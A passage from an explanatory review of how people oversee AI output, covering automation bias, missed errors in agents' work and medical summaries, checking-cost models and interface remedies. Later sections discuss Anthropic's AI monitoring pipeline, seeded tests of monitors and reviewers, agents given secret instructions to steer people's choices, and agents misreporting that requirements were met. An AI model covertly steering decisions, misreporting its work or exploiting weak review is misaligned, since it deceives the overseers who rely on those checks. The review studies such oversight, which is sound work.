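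The second study tried three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the sequence of steps, a cited text explained the answer, and a "specification" listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. Participants recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the cited text and 65% with the specification. They saw different questions with each display, which may account for some of the difference.

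Participants who accepted a wrong answer most often justified it by saying the process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". For the aquarium, a plan to find the ticket prices, multiply by four visits and compare the total with the cost of the passes would be logical even if one of the prices were a guess.

A sensible plan is weak evidence that an answer is right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one answer in ten is wrong, and that the plan looks sensible for 95% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, seeing a sensible plan lowers the chance of an error only from 10% to about 9%. Checking the page where the agent claims to have found the child's price would tell a reviewer much more, because that page should contain the price if the answer is right and may well not if it is wrong.

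For the third study, the researchers linked the specification directly to the agent's steps and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers in the original display and four in the new one. Half of the eight answers were wrong. The counts in the first two rows below follow from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
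| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues do not consider a meaningful improvement. The increase came from participants wrongly rejecting two fewer correct answers, as they caught the same number of errors as before. They caught errors about 41 seconds faster on average, but with so few participants, the data are also compatible with no time saved.

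The rise in confidence is the more worrying result, though it is also uncertain. When participants missed an error with the new display, they felt surer of their mistaken judgment. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the display's green ticks contributed to this confidence. The researchers wrote the display's contents by hand to follow the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, that requirement still got a green tick.

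Participants tended to check what was easy to verify, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. One doubted that the agent's search was complete but had no way to test it: "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong". The emergency doctor has the same difficulty when a summary omits the thicker calf.

### Activity is not the same as checking

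A reviewer can work hard and still examine the wrong thing. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three easily confused kinds of oversight. *Perceived oversight* is how carefully and successfully people think they have evaluated an agent's work. *Behavioural oversight* is what they visibly do, such as running tests or asking questions. *Effective oversight* is whether they find and fix defects.

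In the experiment, 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly broken in two, and silently defective in two, where it still passed the automatic checks that participants had to run before finishing. Participants were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality. The experiment tested finished work rather than a summary of evidence, but a passed check resembles a very short, reassuring summary.

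Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The table shows how many attempts reached each stage of the main route to a fix.

| Stage | Attempts, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the compulsory check | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Understood what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

Participants fixed the two remaining defects by other means, one through a general check and one by reading the code.

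In one task, the agent wrote a program to total a member's charges, but the program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this defect, and neither would testing a cancelled charge, although that test checks a real requirement. A participant could expose the defect by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

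The largest drop in the table is from activity of any kind to activity aimed at a particular risk. In 23 attempts, people did only general checks, such as asking the agent to "check" its own code. Similarly, a hospital that counted clicks would record five acts of verification when a doctor opened five citations in a summary, even if all five led to heart scans and cardiology letters that could not reveal a clot.

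Participants' confidence did not indicate whether they had fixed the defect. After 34 of the 43 attempts that left the defect in place, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they caught. This comparison is only valid within one person, because people may use the rating scale differently.

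Time was a better sign of whether participants resolved a silent defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the ones they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they missed, though part of that gap could be the time it took to repair the code. They also spent a larger share of the successful attempts without typing, 62% compared with 43%, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A monitoring system that treated keystrokes as a sign of attention could therefore rate the unsuccessful attempts as more attentive.

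The catch rate varied from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so the average of 39% applies to these defects and not to programmers in general. Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, although the groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

People reviewed better after learning that they had missed something. Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how their first three programs had done, and the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51%. Participants checked about as often as before, but they chose better checks and understood more of the results. Their confidence barely changed. Practice may account for some of the gain.

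A visible failure may also have made people more careful, but only briefly. People resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after visibly broken code, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. It fits Parasuraman and Manzey's account of attention, in which people stop watching a source that seems to be working.

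### The shortcuts people choose

The people in these experiments had one task at a time and knew they were in a study. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers about how they oversee coding agents at work. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at the same large company.

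The developers said they reviewed substitutes for the code. Some judged the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Some relied on passing tests, and others skimmed the agent's explanations and summaries of its changes. One compared the summary with the stated reasons and concluded the agent had done the right thing. That comparison can reveal a contradiction in the agent's account, but if the account is consistent but wrong, the reviewer will approve it.

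Unfamiliar work made these substitutes more attractive. One developer released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. "I reviewed every line and they looked legit", they said. The developer made a real effort, but somebody new to a language has little idea what a wrong line looks like. Another developer gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when the results matched. Agreement helps less if both agents make the same mistakes, as the language models that Nadkarni and Omar tested often did.

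Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness, because agents produce more code than anyone can read closely, and each correction can change several files that then need another review. The developers also adjusted their effort to the stakes. One let an agent "run wild" on prototypes, while another read and approved every line of code that colleagues would depend on. The interviews cannot show how many errors any of these habits let through.

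Requiring users to approve an AI's work does not remove the temptation to trust it unchecked. Islam, Sami and colleagues (*Usable Is Not Enough*, 2026) built CoSLR, a tool that drafts literature reviews and stops at certain points until the user approves its work. After using it for about 15 minutes, 63 people rated how much they would trust its summaries without additional human checking. The average was 3.02 out of five, and 35% gave a four or a five. Those who expected the tool to save them more time tended to trust unchecked summaries more, though the association was fairly weak.

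This study was about AI summaries of evidence, which are more like chart summaries than computer code is. But Islam and colleagues measured people's reported trust, not whether they checked the summaries, and a person can trust a summary and still verify it.

### What checking costs

Checking takes time, and sometimes the time is worth more than the errors it would catch. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works through the case of a one-page brief with financial figures for three companies. A reviewer can look up any line of the companies' accounts in three minutes, and nine lookups cover everything. If a wrong figure gets through, somebody later spends ten hours dealing with it. For a draft that is wrong with probability *q*:

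cost of checking every line = 9 × 3 = 27 minutes

expected cost of checking nothing = *q* × 600 minutes

Skipping the check saves 27 minutes per draft but loses an average of 600 minutes for each wrong draft, so the savings and losses are equal when the share of wrong drafts, *q*, is 27/600, or 4.5%. If 2% of drafts are wrong, skipping the check loses an average of 12 minutes per draft, which is less than the 27 it saves. If 10% are wrong, it loses 60. By this reckoning, approving drafts unread is sensible at 2% and wastes time at 10%, although it looks like rubber-stamping in both cases.

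The calculation assumes that a full check finds every error. If it finds only half of them, it prevents half the later cost, and the threshold doubles to 9%. An organisation whose reviewers catch few errors therefore has less reason to give them time, and with less time they could catch even fewer.

A reviewer also has to know the error rate, and can learn it only by checking drafts. Lijo estimates that a reviewer would have to thoroughly audit about 67 consecutive drafts, and find them all correct, to be reasonably sure that the error rate is below 4.5%. The result would apply only to that kind of task, so a hospital could not use an audit of routine check-up summaries to justify skipping the review of emergency ones.

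In a more general version of the model, the reviewer can stop at any point. Suppose that finding an error, if there is one, takes five minutes on average, and that catching it saves 590 minutes (600 minus ten for the repair). Another minute of checking is then worthwhile if the chance that an error remains is above 5/590, or about 0.85%. A reviewer who follows this rule would miss wrong figures in about 0.85% of drafts, whether the AI erred in 5% or 30% of them. A better AI system would save her time but would not make the final drafts more accurate until it was good enough that she could stop checking altogether.

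Lijo tested parts of the theory on AI reviewers, not on people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed briefs drafted by a smaller model, with the costs of lookups and errors written into its instructions. It nearly always checked either every line or none. When the stated error rate was 2%, it checked no lines in about three-quarters of reviews. At 10% and above, it always checked every line.

A false statement about reliability was enough to make an AI reviewer miss errors it otherwise caught. In one test, 30% of the draft briefs were wrong, but the instructions gave the figure as 3%. The reviewer made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews and let nine wrong briefs through, compared with none when it had the true figure. Adding an instruction to treat the stated record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

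People may respond differently. The students in Skitka's study thought their flight aid was less reliable than it was, yet they still followed most of its wrong instructions, so misplaced trust in a reliability figure cannot fully explain their behavior.

Lijo also applies the accounting to an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, which tested general AI assistance for human consultants on a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took an average of 37.7 minutes, and 84.5% of them got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it took 26.2 minutes, and 60% were right. The assistance saved 11.5 minutes per consultant but added 24.5 wrong answers per hundred, so it saved time overall only if undoing a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes (11.5 ÷ 0.245).

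The harm of missing a clot in the breathless woman can't be measured in minutes, because it can kill her. Almost any error rate in the summaries would justify searching her record, but if a doctor spends an hour on it, other patients wait that hour. Doctors can't verify every summary, even if the hospital asks them to, unless it gives them enough time.

### Who pays for a missed error?

The 4.5% threshold gives every minute the same weight, no matter who loses it. But the reviewer spends the 27 minutes herself, while most of the 600 may fall on a colleague or a client. If she would lose only 60 of those 600 minutes, her own threshold is 27/60, or 45%. Between 4.5% and 45%, approving drafts unread saves her time on average, even though it is bad for the organisation.

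Deadlines and targets can encourage rubber-stamping. If a manager records how many summaries a doctor approves in an hour but not how many errors she catches, careful checking lowers her recorded performance, while missing an error doesn't affect it. One of Dissanayake's participants reasoned similarly, saying that the tasks felt low-stakes and did not seem to deserve more effort.

Malpractice risk works at a later point. It can influence a doctor who has already checked the account and suspects that it is wrong. Suppose she puts the chance that the AI is wrong at *p*. If she accepts a wrong account, she expects a personal cost *A*, and if she rejects a correct one, a personal cost *R*. These costs might include a lawsuit or a damaged reputation. Rejecting the account is better for her when

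*p* × *A* > (1 − *p*) × *R*, or *p* > *R* ÷ (*A* + *R*)

Suppose a doctor has to approve or reject an AI-written account. If approving a wrong account would be as bad for her as rejecting a correct one, she should reject the account whenever she thinks it is more likely wrong than right. If rejecting a correct account would be three times as bad for her, she should reject it only when she is at least 75% sure it is wrong. If she thinks there is a 60% chance that it is wrong, she would then approve it even though she thinks it is probably wrong.

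Wrongly rejecting an AI account could well put a doctor at more legal risk than wrongly accepting one. Suppose the account names a clot, the doctor dismisses it, and the patient turns out to have one. The patient's lawyer can show jurors a written warning that the doctor saw and set aside. If she had accepted an account that wrongly blamed heart failure, she could at least point out that it supported her diagnosis. That defence would fail if the court expected her to check the account, and this expectation would raise *A* and push her towards more scrutiny.

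Legal risk should make doctors more reluctant to dismiss an AI warning than to investigate further after AI reassurance. If the AI account plays down the possibility of a clot and the doctor wrongly orders a scan anyway, the only harm may be an unnecessary scan. An account that only selects evidence is less useful to a lawyer suing the doctor, because it contains no diagnosis for her to have rejected. The omitted physiotherapist's note, however, would still be in the patient's record.

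These incentives also complicate seeded tests. A doctor who knows that nobody can sue her over a test case may reject a wrong account she would approve on the ward. A researcher could ask doctors to privately record how likely they think an error is, then compare those estimates with what they formally approve. If the doctors recognise many errors but reject few, more training in spotting errors would not address the main problem.

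### Fifty records a week

AI developers depend on human review of agents that write their code and help build their next models. A mistaken approval could leave harmful behaviour in place while the agent continues to work. According to Pistillo and colleagues, people at Anthropic read about 50 records of agents' activity a week. AI monitors first flag roughly 100,000 records, then automated filtering and AI summarization narrow them down to those 50. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's own account, gives the same figure and says the readers are researchers who specialise in controlling AI systems.

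About one flagged record in 2,000 therefore reaches a person. This may be a sensible use of experts' time if most flags are false alarms, but readers can catch only the serious cases that reach them. In a hypothetical example, if the automated steps forward 80% of the serious cases and the readers recognise 60% of those, the combined catch rate is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%. Even perfect readers could raise it only to 80%. The same multiplication applies to any such chain.

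Readers' judgment may also depend on what the summaries emphasise. If an agent deletes another team's files while repairing a fault, one accurate summary might begin with the successful repair and another with the deletion. Grunde-McLaughlin's participants accepted wrong answers because the process looked reasonable, and a well-organised summary can make almost any process look reasonable. Nobody has shown that this happens to Anthropic's readers, who are specialists looking for misbehaviour rather than office workers checking ticket prices.

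Anthropic has described a related system for reviewing how people use its models, in which a model summarises individual interactions, then combines hundreds of those summaries into a report on overall patterns of use and possible harms. The report cites representative interactions that people can open, which makes its claims easier to verify, as the citations in Duke's Scout do. But the model also chooses these interactions, so a reviewer who opens no others is checking the model's conclusions only against evidence it selected.

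Human review is unusually easy to measure here because there are so few records. If Anthropic added five seeded cases a week to the 50 real ones, the readers would have 10% more to read. After a year they would have judged 260 seeded cases, enough to estimate their overall catch rate to within about six percentage points. Anthropic could also include harmless records to measure how often the readers raise false alarms.

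Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, propose running seeded tests of this kind on the whole chain of AI monitors and human reviewers. Apollo has already tested AI monitors by planting failures in real agent records. By November 2026, nobody had published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

They would also plant flawed proposals among the important decisions that a company reserves for people, such as whether to release a model, and count how many the responsible person rejects. In support, they cite a trial in which AI agents had secret instructions to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. Interpreting that figure also requires a baseline, which is how often people would have chosen the same option with a neutral agent. If the baseline were 80%, the agent changed few decisions, but if it were only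 50%, the agent changed many.

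## Which changes to summaries and workflows help reviewers catch errors?

A seeded test can show a hospital that its doctors miss too many errors in AI accounts, but not how to help them catch more. Researchers have tried changing when people see the account, what it contains, and what people know about its reliability. Most of these studies tested AI diagnoses or other recommendations. Only the study of linked chart summaries tested evidence summaries. Several studies report average accuracy, which can rise without anyone catching more errors if people follow correct advice more often.

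### Thinking before the AI answers

A doctor who writes down her own hypotheses before reading an AI account can compare the two. This is a form of *cognitive forcing*, a step at the moment of decision that interrupts a quick judgment and makes the person think it through. The idea comes from medicine, where examples include checklists, a pause before settling on a diagnosis, and a requirement to rule out an alternative.

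Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied cognitive forcing to AI advice. They argue that people seldom weigh each explanation an AI gives, and instead form a general impression of how competent the system is. If so, better explanations are of little use to people who don't read them closely.

In one experiment, 199 online workers looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they either answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or clicked a button to see it.

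| Outcome | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of AI errors that people corrected, but they still did much worse on the meals the AI got wrong than people without AI did. Average accuracy hardly changed. Since the AI got a quarter of the meals wrong, the figures imply that forcing lowered accuracy on the other meals from about 72% to 67%, a drop small enough to be chance. If the drop is real, forcing would reduce average accuracy whenever the AI erred in fewer than about one case in five, although it could still be worthwhile where a missed error does great harm.

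The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer having people answer first over making them wait 30 seconds. Participants found the forcing designs more complex. Those who trusted and liked their version more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a hospital that chose between designs by satisfaction survey could easily pick the less safe one. On the full task, which included choosing the replacement, people who enjoy demanding thinking showed the clearest gains.

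Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation in AI conversations, cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing interventions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis did no better than those who saw it first.

A reviewer who records her view before reading the summary also needs something to base it on. The emergency doctor can't form a view from several hundred unread documents, but she can briefly examine the patient before she opens the summary. If she then writes "heart failure, clot or infection", a summary that deals only with heart failure will look incomplete to her. An on-call engineer could do the same with the alert and a basic dashboard. This takes a few minutes, and the reviewer has to ask her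 first questions without the summary.

### Prompts about responsibility

When the AI disagrees with a view the reviewer has already recorded, she has to decide which of them is right. Liu and Wu, in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested whether statements about responsibility affect that decision. Between December 2025 and January 2026 they randomised 105 licensed physicians to four groups and analysed the 96 who passed attention checks, 24 in each group.

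Every physician diagnosed ten written cases adapted from the Chinese medical licensing examination. For each case, they recorded a diagnosis and their confidence, then saw a diagnosis and rationale from GPT-5.2. The system asked whether they wanted to revise only if the two diagnoses differed. Because all four groups answered before seeing the AI's diagnosis, the experiment cannot show whether answering first helps.

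| Message about responsibility | Final diagnosis correct | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.2% | 15.0 points |
| The physician is fully responsible | 59.6% | 19.3 points |
| The physician and the AI's developers share it equally | 49.6% | 38.3 points |
| Prompts about responsibility when physician and AI disagree | 71.7% | 4.0 points |

The prompts shown at disagreements raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points compared with no message (confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). Telling physicians they were fully responsible made no difference, which fits the earlier finding that holding airline pilots accountable did not reduce their automation bias. The lower accuracy with equal responsibility could be due to chance, but the larger gap between confidence and accuracy probably is not.

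Liu and Wu do not separate the cases GPT-5.2 got right from those it got wrong, so we cannot tell from the 71.7% whether the prompts helped physicians catch AI errors. The physicians who saw the prompts agreed with the AI and changed their diagnoses more often than the control group did, so they may have gained mainly by accepting correct advice. The equal-responsibility group also changed its diagnoses more often but was less accurate. The prompts may have made physicians more selective about which advice they accepted, but with 24 people in each group, chance may also have contributed.

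A more basic limitation is that the prompts appear only when the physician and the AI disagree, and the most dangerous errors may be those on which they agree. If the emergency doctor writes "heart failure" and the AI names heart failure too, no prompt appears. Nadkarni and Omar found that the same details tend to mislead clinicians and models, so both could often make the same error. Liu and Wu also warn that frequent prompts may lose their effect as doctors get used to them.

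### Changing the explanation

An explanation that exposes weak reasoning should help a reviewer catch errors. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three formats for GPT-4's answers in an experiment with 101 US radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases from short descriptions and scans. One group worked without AI. The other groups saw either GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its five most likely diagnoses in order with a short justification for each, or its step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. The researchers left the model's mistakes in place.

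| Format | Model's first diagnosis correct | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed a correct diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges reflect whether the model's explanation was sound. When the model was right, following it meant getting the case right, so the fourth column also gives the radiologists' accuracy. When the model was wrong, their accuracy was at most 100% minus the last column, or about 70% with reasoning, 69–75% with a diagnosis alone, and only 20–37% with the ranked list.

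Only the reasoning format significantly improved average accuracy. Reasoning may have helped physicians identify and correct the model's errors, as Spitzer and colleagues conclude, but only compared with the ranked list. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. The reasoning group did better overall partly because the model was right more often when it reasoned step by step.

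Two further analyses tried to remove that advantage, with different results. Radiologists still did best with reasoning after statistical adjustment for the correctness of the model's output. They no longer did best with it when the researchers kept only the cases in which the output was equally right or wrong in all three formats. In those cases, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with reasoning, 95.8% with the ranked list and 89.6% with a diagnosis alone. With accuracy that high, the model was probably right in nearly all of these cases, so they provide little evidence about how people catch errors.

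The result for the ranked list is awkward because adding alternatives is an obvious way to improve a one-sided account. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses feels complete, so doctors stop looking for a sixth. The comparison is imperfect because the model's first diagnosis was wrong in seven cases with the list and four with the reasoning, and the seven may have been harder. Each diagnosis also came with a justification for why it might be right, but not necessarily with the evidence against it.

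Longer explanations also take time to read. The reasoning averaged 189 words and the ranked list 209, compared with 63 for the diagnosis alone. Radiologists found all three formats about equally helpful, so asking them would not have shown which one led them to accept wrong answers.

*AI Watchdog* reports that, across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. Sánchez argues that checking a fluent diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching it alone. If so, these findings suggest that explanations would not reduce overreliance on such a diagnosis.

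### Showing the paths not taken

Reviewers rarely think of alternatives on their own. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) tested whether displaying them helps. Its 48 participants knew some statistics and reviewed data analyses by an AI agent. One question was whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs. Analysts can make several defensible choices with such data, such as which other factors to adjust for, and the results ranged from a negative effect to a positive one.

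Participants stated their belief about the answer, reviewed the agent's work and stated their belief again. Each did this once with a single analysis, always one with an extreme result, and once with either three or nine analyses side by side. The researchers measured how far the extreme result moved them:

weight of advice = (belief afterwards − belief before) ÷ (AI's result − belief before)

When participants saw several analyses, they gave extreme results less weight, by an average of 0.28, and their final beliefs were closer to the middle of the range. A weight of 0.6, for example, means that someone who first guessed 0 and then saw a result of 10 ended at 6. Participants who saw several analyses also took 138 seconds longer and reported a higher mental load. Going from three analyses to nine seemed to bring only modest further benefits, though the groups were too small to be sure.

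When the researchers asked participants what they would do next, only six of the 48 proposed a specific alternative, such as another factor to adjust for. The others may not have been careless, since one wanted to try other approaches but could not think of suitable ones without help.

The task had no correct answer, so the experiment measured how strongly one result influenced people, not whether they caught errors. Moving towards the middle makes sense when several analyses are equally defensible, but a doctor choosing between heart failure and a blood clot can't average them. Seeing the alternatives would instead help her work out which test could distinguish between them.

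The agent's analyses differed in the choices that produced them, so a diagnostic tool would need more than a longer list of diseases to match these displays. It would have to search the record more than once, starting each time from a different hypothesis. A tool that investigates outages could search the same way.

| Search | Breathless patient | Checkout outage |
|---|---|---|
| First | Heart failure: heart scans, cardiology letters, changes in weight | The release: code changes, logs from the new servers |
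| Second | A clot: recent operations, findings in the legs, earlier clots | The database: connection log, other teams' jobs |
| Third | Infection: temperature, chest X-rays, recent antibiotics | An outside supplier: payment errors, network faults |

The tool would then show, for each explanation, what it found and what the explanation doesn't account for. The second search would look for operations and leg findings, so it could well find the physiotherapist's note. In the outage, the second search would find the 14:05 reporting job. If the tool instead listed three diseases after a single search for heart failure, the list would look balanced, but the evidence behind it would be one-sided.

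Running separate searches is like having several responders with different views of an outage, though copies of one model may still miss the same things. The searches also take more computing and more of the reviewer's time. An extra 138 seconds on each of 20 patients would add 46 minutes to a doctor's shift. A hospital might therefore reserve the fuller display for patients with an unexplained and potentially dangerous problem.

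### Linking claims to sources

GPT-4o wrote the heart failure summaries in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* and ended each with references that gave the type and date of the source notes. Eight physicians answered questions about eight patients. They had a summary and the record for half of the patients, and only the record for the others.

The eight physicians took an average of 9.45 minutes with the summary and 10.30 minutes without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. They answered 86.7% of the questions correctly with it and 88.1% without it. Seven still said that the summaries would save them time. Physicians who relied on the summary for more of the questions finished faster, but they chose how much to use it, so they may have relied on it most when the questions were easy.

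The physicians valued the references, and some asked to be able to see a source by hovering over the claim. The study measured how well the physicians found known facts. The researchers planted no errors, so the study does not show that references helped the physicians catch them.

A reviewer who follows a link can catch an invented or altered claim, because the source passage won't support it. Links don't help with omitted facts, such as the woman's thicker calf, because the summary has no sentence to link from.

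Links to source passages can support only some negative statements. A link can support "no recent surgery" if a colleague asked the patient and wrote down the answer. If the model found no mention of surgery, no single passage can support the claim, and the doctor needs to know which records the model searched. The physicians in the study seem to have understood this. They relied on the summary alone for 82.7% of the questions about heart procedures, but for only 27.6% of those about reasons not to prescribe ACE inhibitors, a common group of heart drugs. The second type of question often required them to establish that something was absent.

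They were right to be cautious, because the tool's input excluded emergency department notes and records from other institutions, and it included laboratory results only if they were quoted in a note. A summary could state such exclusions in one line.

Reviewers would be more likely to find omissions if they could start from the record instead of the summary. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) use ordinary software to group an agent's actions with their sources before any model judges them. This grouping usually helped AI monitors find decisions that a user should check, but the main tests did not involve human reviewers.

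### Warning people about errors

A warning is the easiest of these remedies to add. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested it in three experiments. Participants diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether an image contained more dark or light cells. A simulated AI advised them on 60 images and gave wrong advice on ten, all with the same mix of cells. Participants then classified 25 images without the AI.

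The table shows how often people misclassified the images that the AI got wrong, while its advice was on the screen.

| Experiment | Message | With message | Without message | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 29% | |
| 1 (same students) | 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 29% | |
| 2 (198 people) | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 30% | |
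| 3 (243 people) | Same as in experiment 2 | 32% | 35% | 4% |

Vicente and Matute recommend emphasising an AI's error rate over its accuracy rate. Their first experiment gives this some support. Students told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time did significantly better than students who read no message, but only on the second half of the AI's errors. Their results did not differ significantly from those of students told that it was right 80% of the time. Neither message seemed to make students reject correct advice.

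The general warning worked in the second experiment but had almost no effect when the third repeated it. In the third, people without AI made very few mistakes on these images, so people who heeded the warning could have avoided nearly all of theirs by judging the images themselves. After the AI was switched off, people who had read the warning misclassified 15% of such images, while those who had not read it misclassified 24% and those who had never had AI advice misclassified 6%. The warning may have weakened the habits people picked up from the AI, though the difference between 15% and 24% was not statistically significant.

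Warnings may do so little because knowing roughly how often an AI fails does not tell people when it has failed. In the first experiment, students who received no information guessed that 22% of the recommendations were wrong, close to the true 17%, yet they followed the AI's bad advice more than the other students did. Similarly, a notice that 5% of chart summaries omit something important gives the emergency doctor no reason to search one patient's record more than another's.

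A warning about a specific case should help more. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, planted errors affected three of the six cases. One group of physicians saw ChatGPT-5.1's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a numerical rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating averaged scores from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other physicians (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

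That is some of the better evidence for any remedy, because the physicians were reviewing advice that contained known errors. But the score covers all six cases, so it does not show what share of the errors they caught. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the general accuracy figure. The planted errors may have been easier for the other models to detect than natural ones. If a misleading detail leads ChatGPT to a wrong diagnosis, it may well lead the other three models to the same one, and the light would then be green. The rating models could warn of an omission only if they read the patient's record as well as the summary.

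### Rewriting the heart failure summary

The rewritten summary below for the breathless woman is written as if the tool still had not retrieved the physiotherapist's note, because a good design should help even when the search fails. The added details are invented. In practice, every stated fact would link to its source.

| Possible cause, most likely first | Evidence for | Evidence against | Not established |
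|---|---|---|---|
| Worsening heart failure | Four-year history; two admissions; ankles swollen at last clinic visit; heart marker raised today | Weight today is the same as at that visit | Whether her heart function has changed; no new scan |
| Clot in the lung | Breathlessness; a clot can also raise the heart marker | No earlier clot in the records examined | Recent surgery; swelling in one leg |
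| Chest infection | Breathlessness | No fever today | Chest X-ray not yet done |

Below the table, the summary would add:

- Records examined: 46 of 412, comprising cardiology letters, discharge letters and today's results.
- Records not examined: physiotherapy (3, the latest from last week), eye clinic (21) and older or routine documents (342). The tool has no access to other hospitals' records.
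- Checks that could change the order: ask about recent operations and compare her calves.

The table lists recent surgery as an open question, which the doctor can settle by asking the patient. In a careless summary, this might have appeared as "no recent surgery". The list of unexamined records may also lead her to the missing fact, since she may wonder why a woman with heart failure saw a physiotherapist last week. Ordinary software should compile that list from the tool's access log, because a list written by the model could be wrong. Grouping the documents by department keeps the list short enough to read.

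If the tool had found the note, the surgery and the calf finding would be added to the evidence for a clot. Under the invented odds from the opening case, the calf finding alone would make a clot the most likely diagnosis.

The doctor would see the patient and write down her own hypotheses before opening the summary. If she and the tool both ranked heart failure first, the system would still prompt her for one finding that could prove that diagnosis wrong. Liu and Wu's prompts would not have appeared in that situation.

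This design follows from the evidence, but nobody has tested it as a whole, and some of its parts could do harm. The ranking might make doctors more likely to accept heart failure, as the ranked list did with wrong diagnoses in the radiology experiment. Listing evidence against each cause is meant to counteract this, but Spitzer and colleagues did not test adding it. Doctors might also stop noticing the list of unexamined records after seeing it on every summary, or skip the whole table on a busy night.

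A trial could give doctors this patient's record with one of four versions of the summary, ranked or unranked, and with or without the list of unexamined records. All four would omit the physiotherapist's note. The main outcome would be whether the doctor asks about surgery, examines the calves or orders a test for a clot before settling on heart failure. The trial should also include patients who do have heart failure, to count the unnecessary scans and minutes of delay that each version causes.
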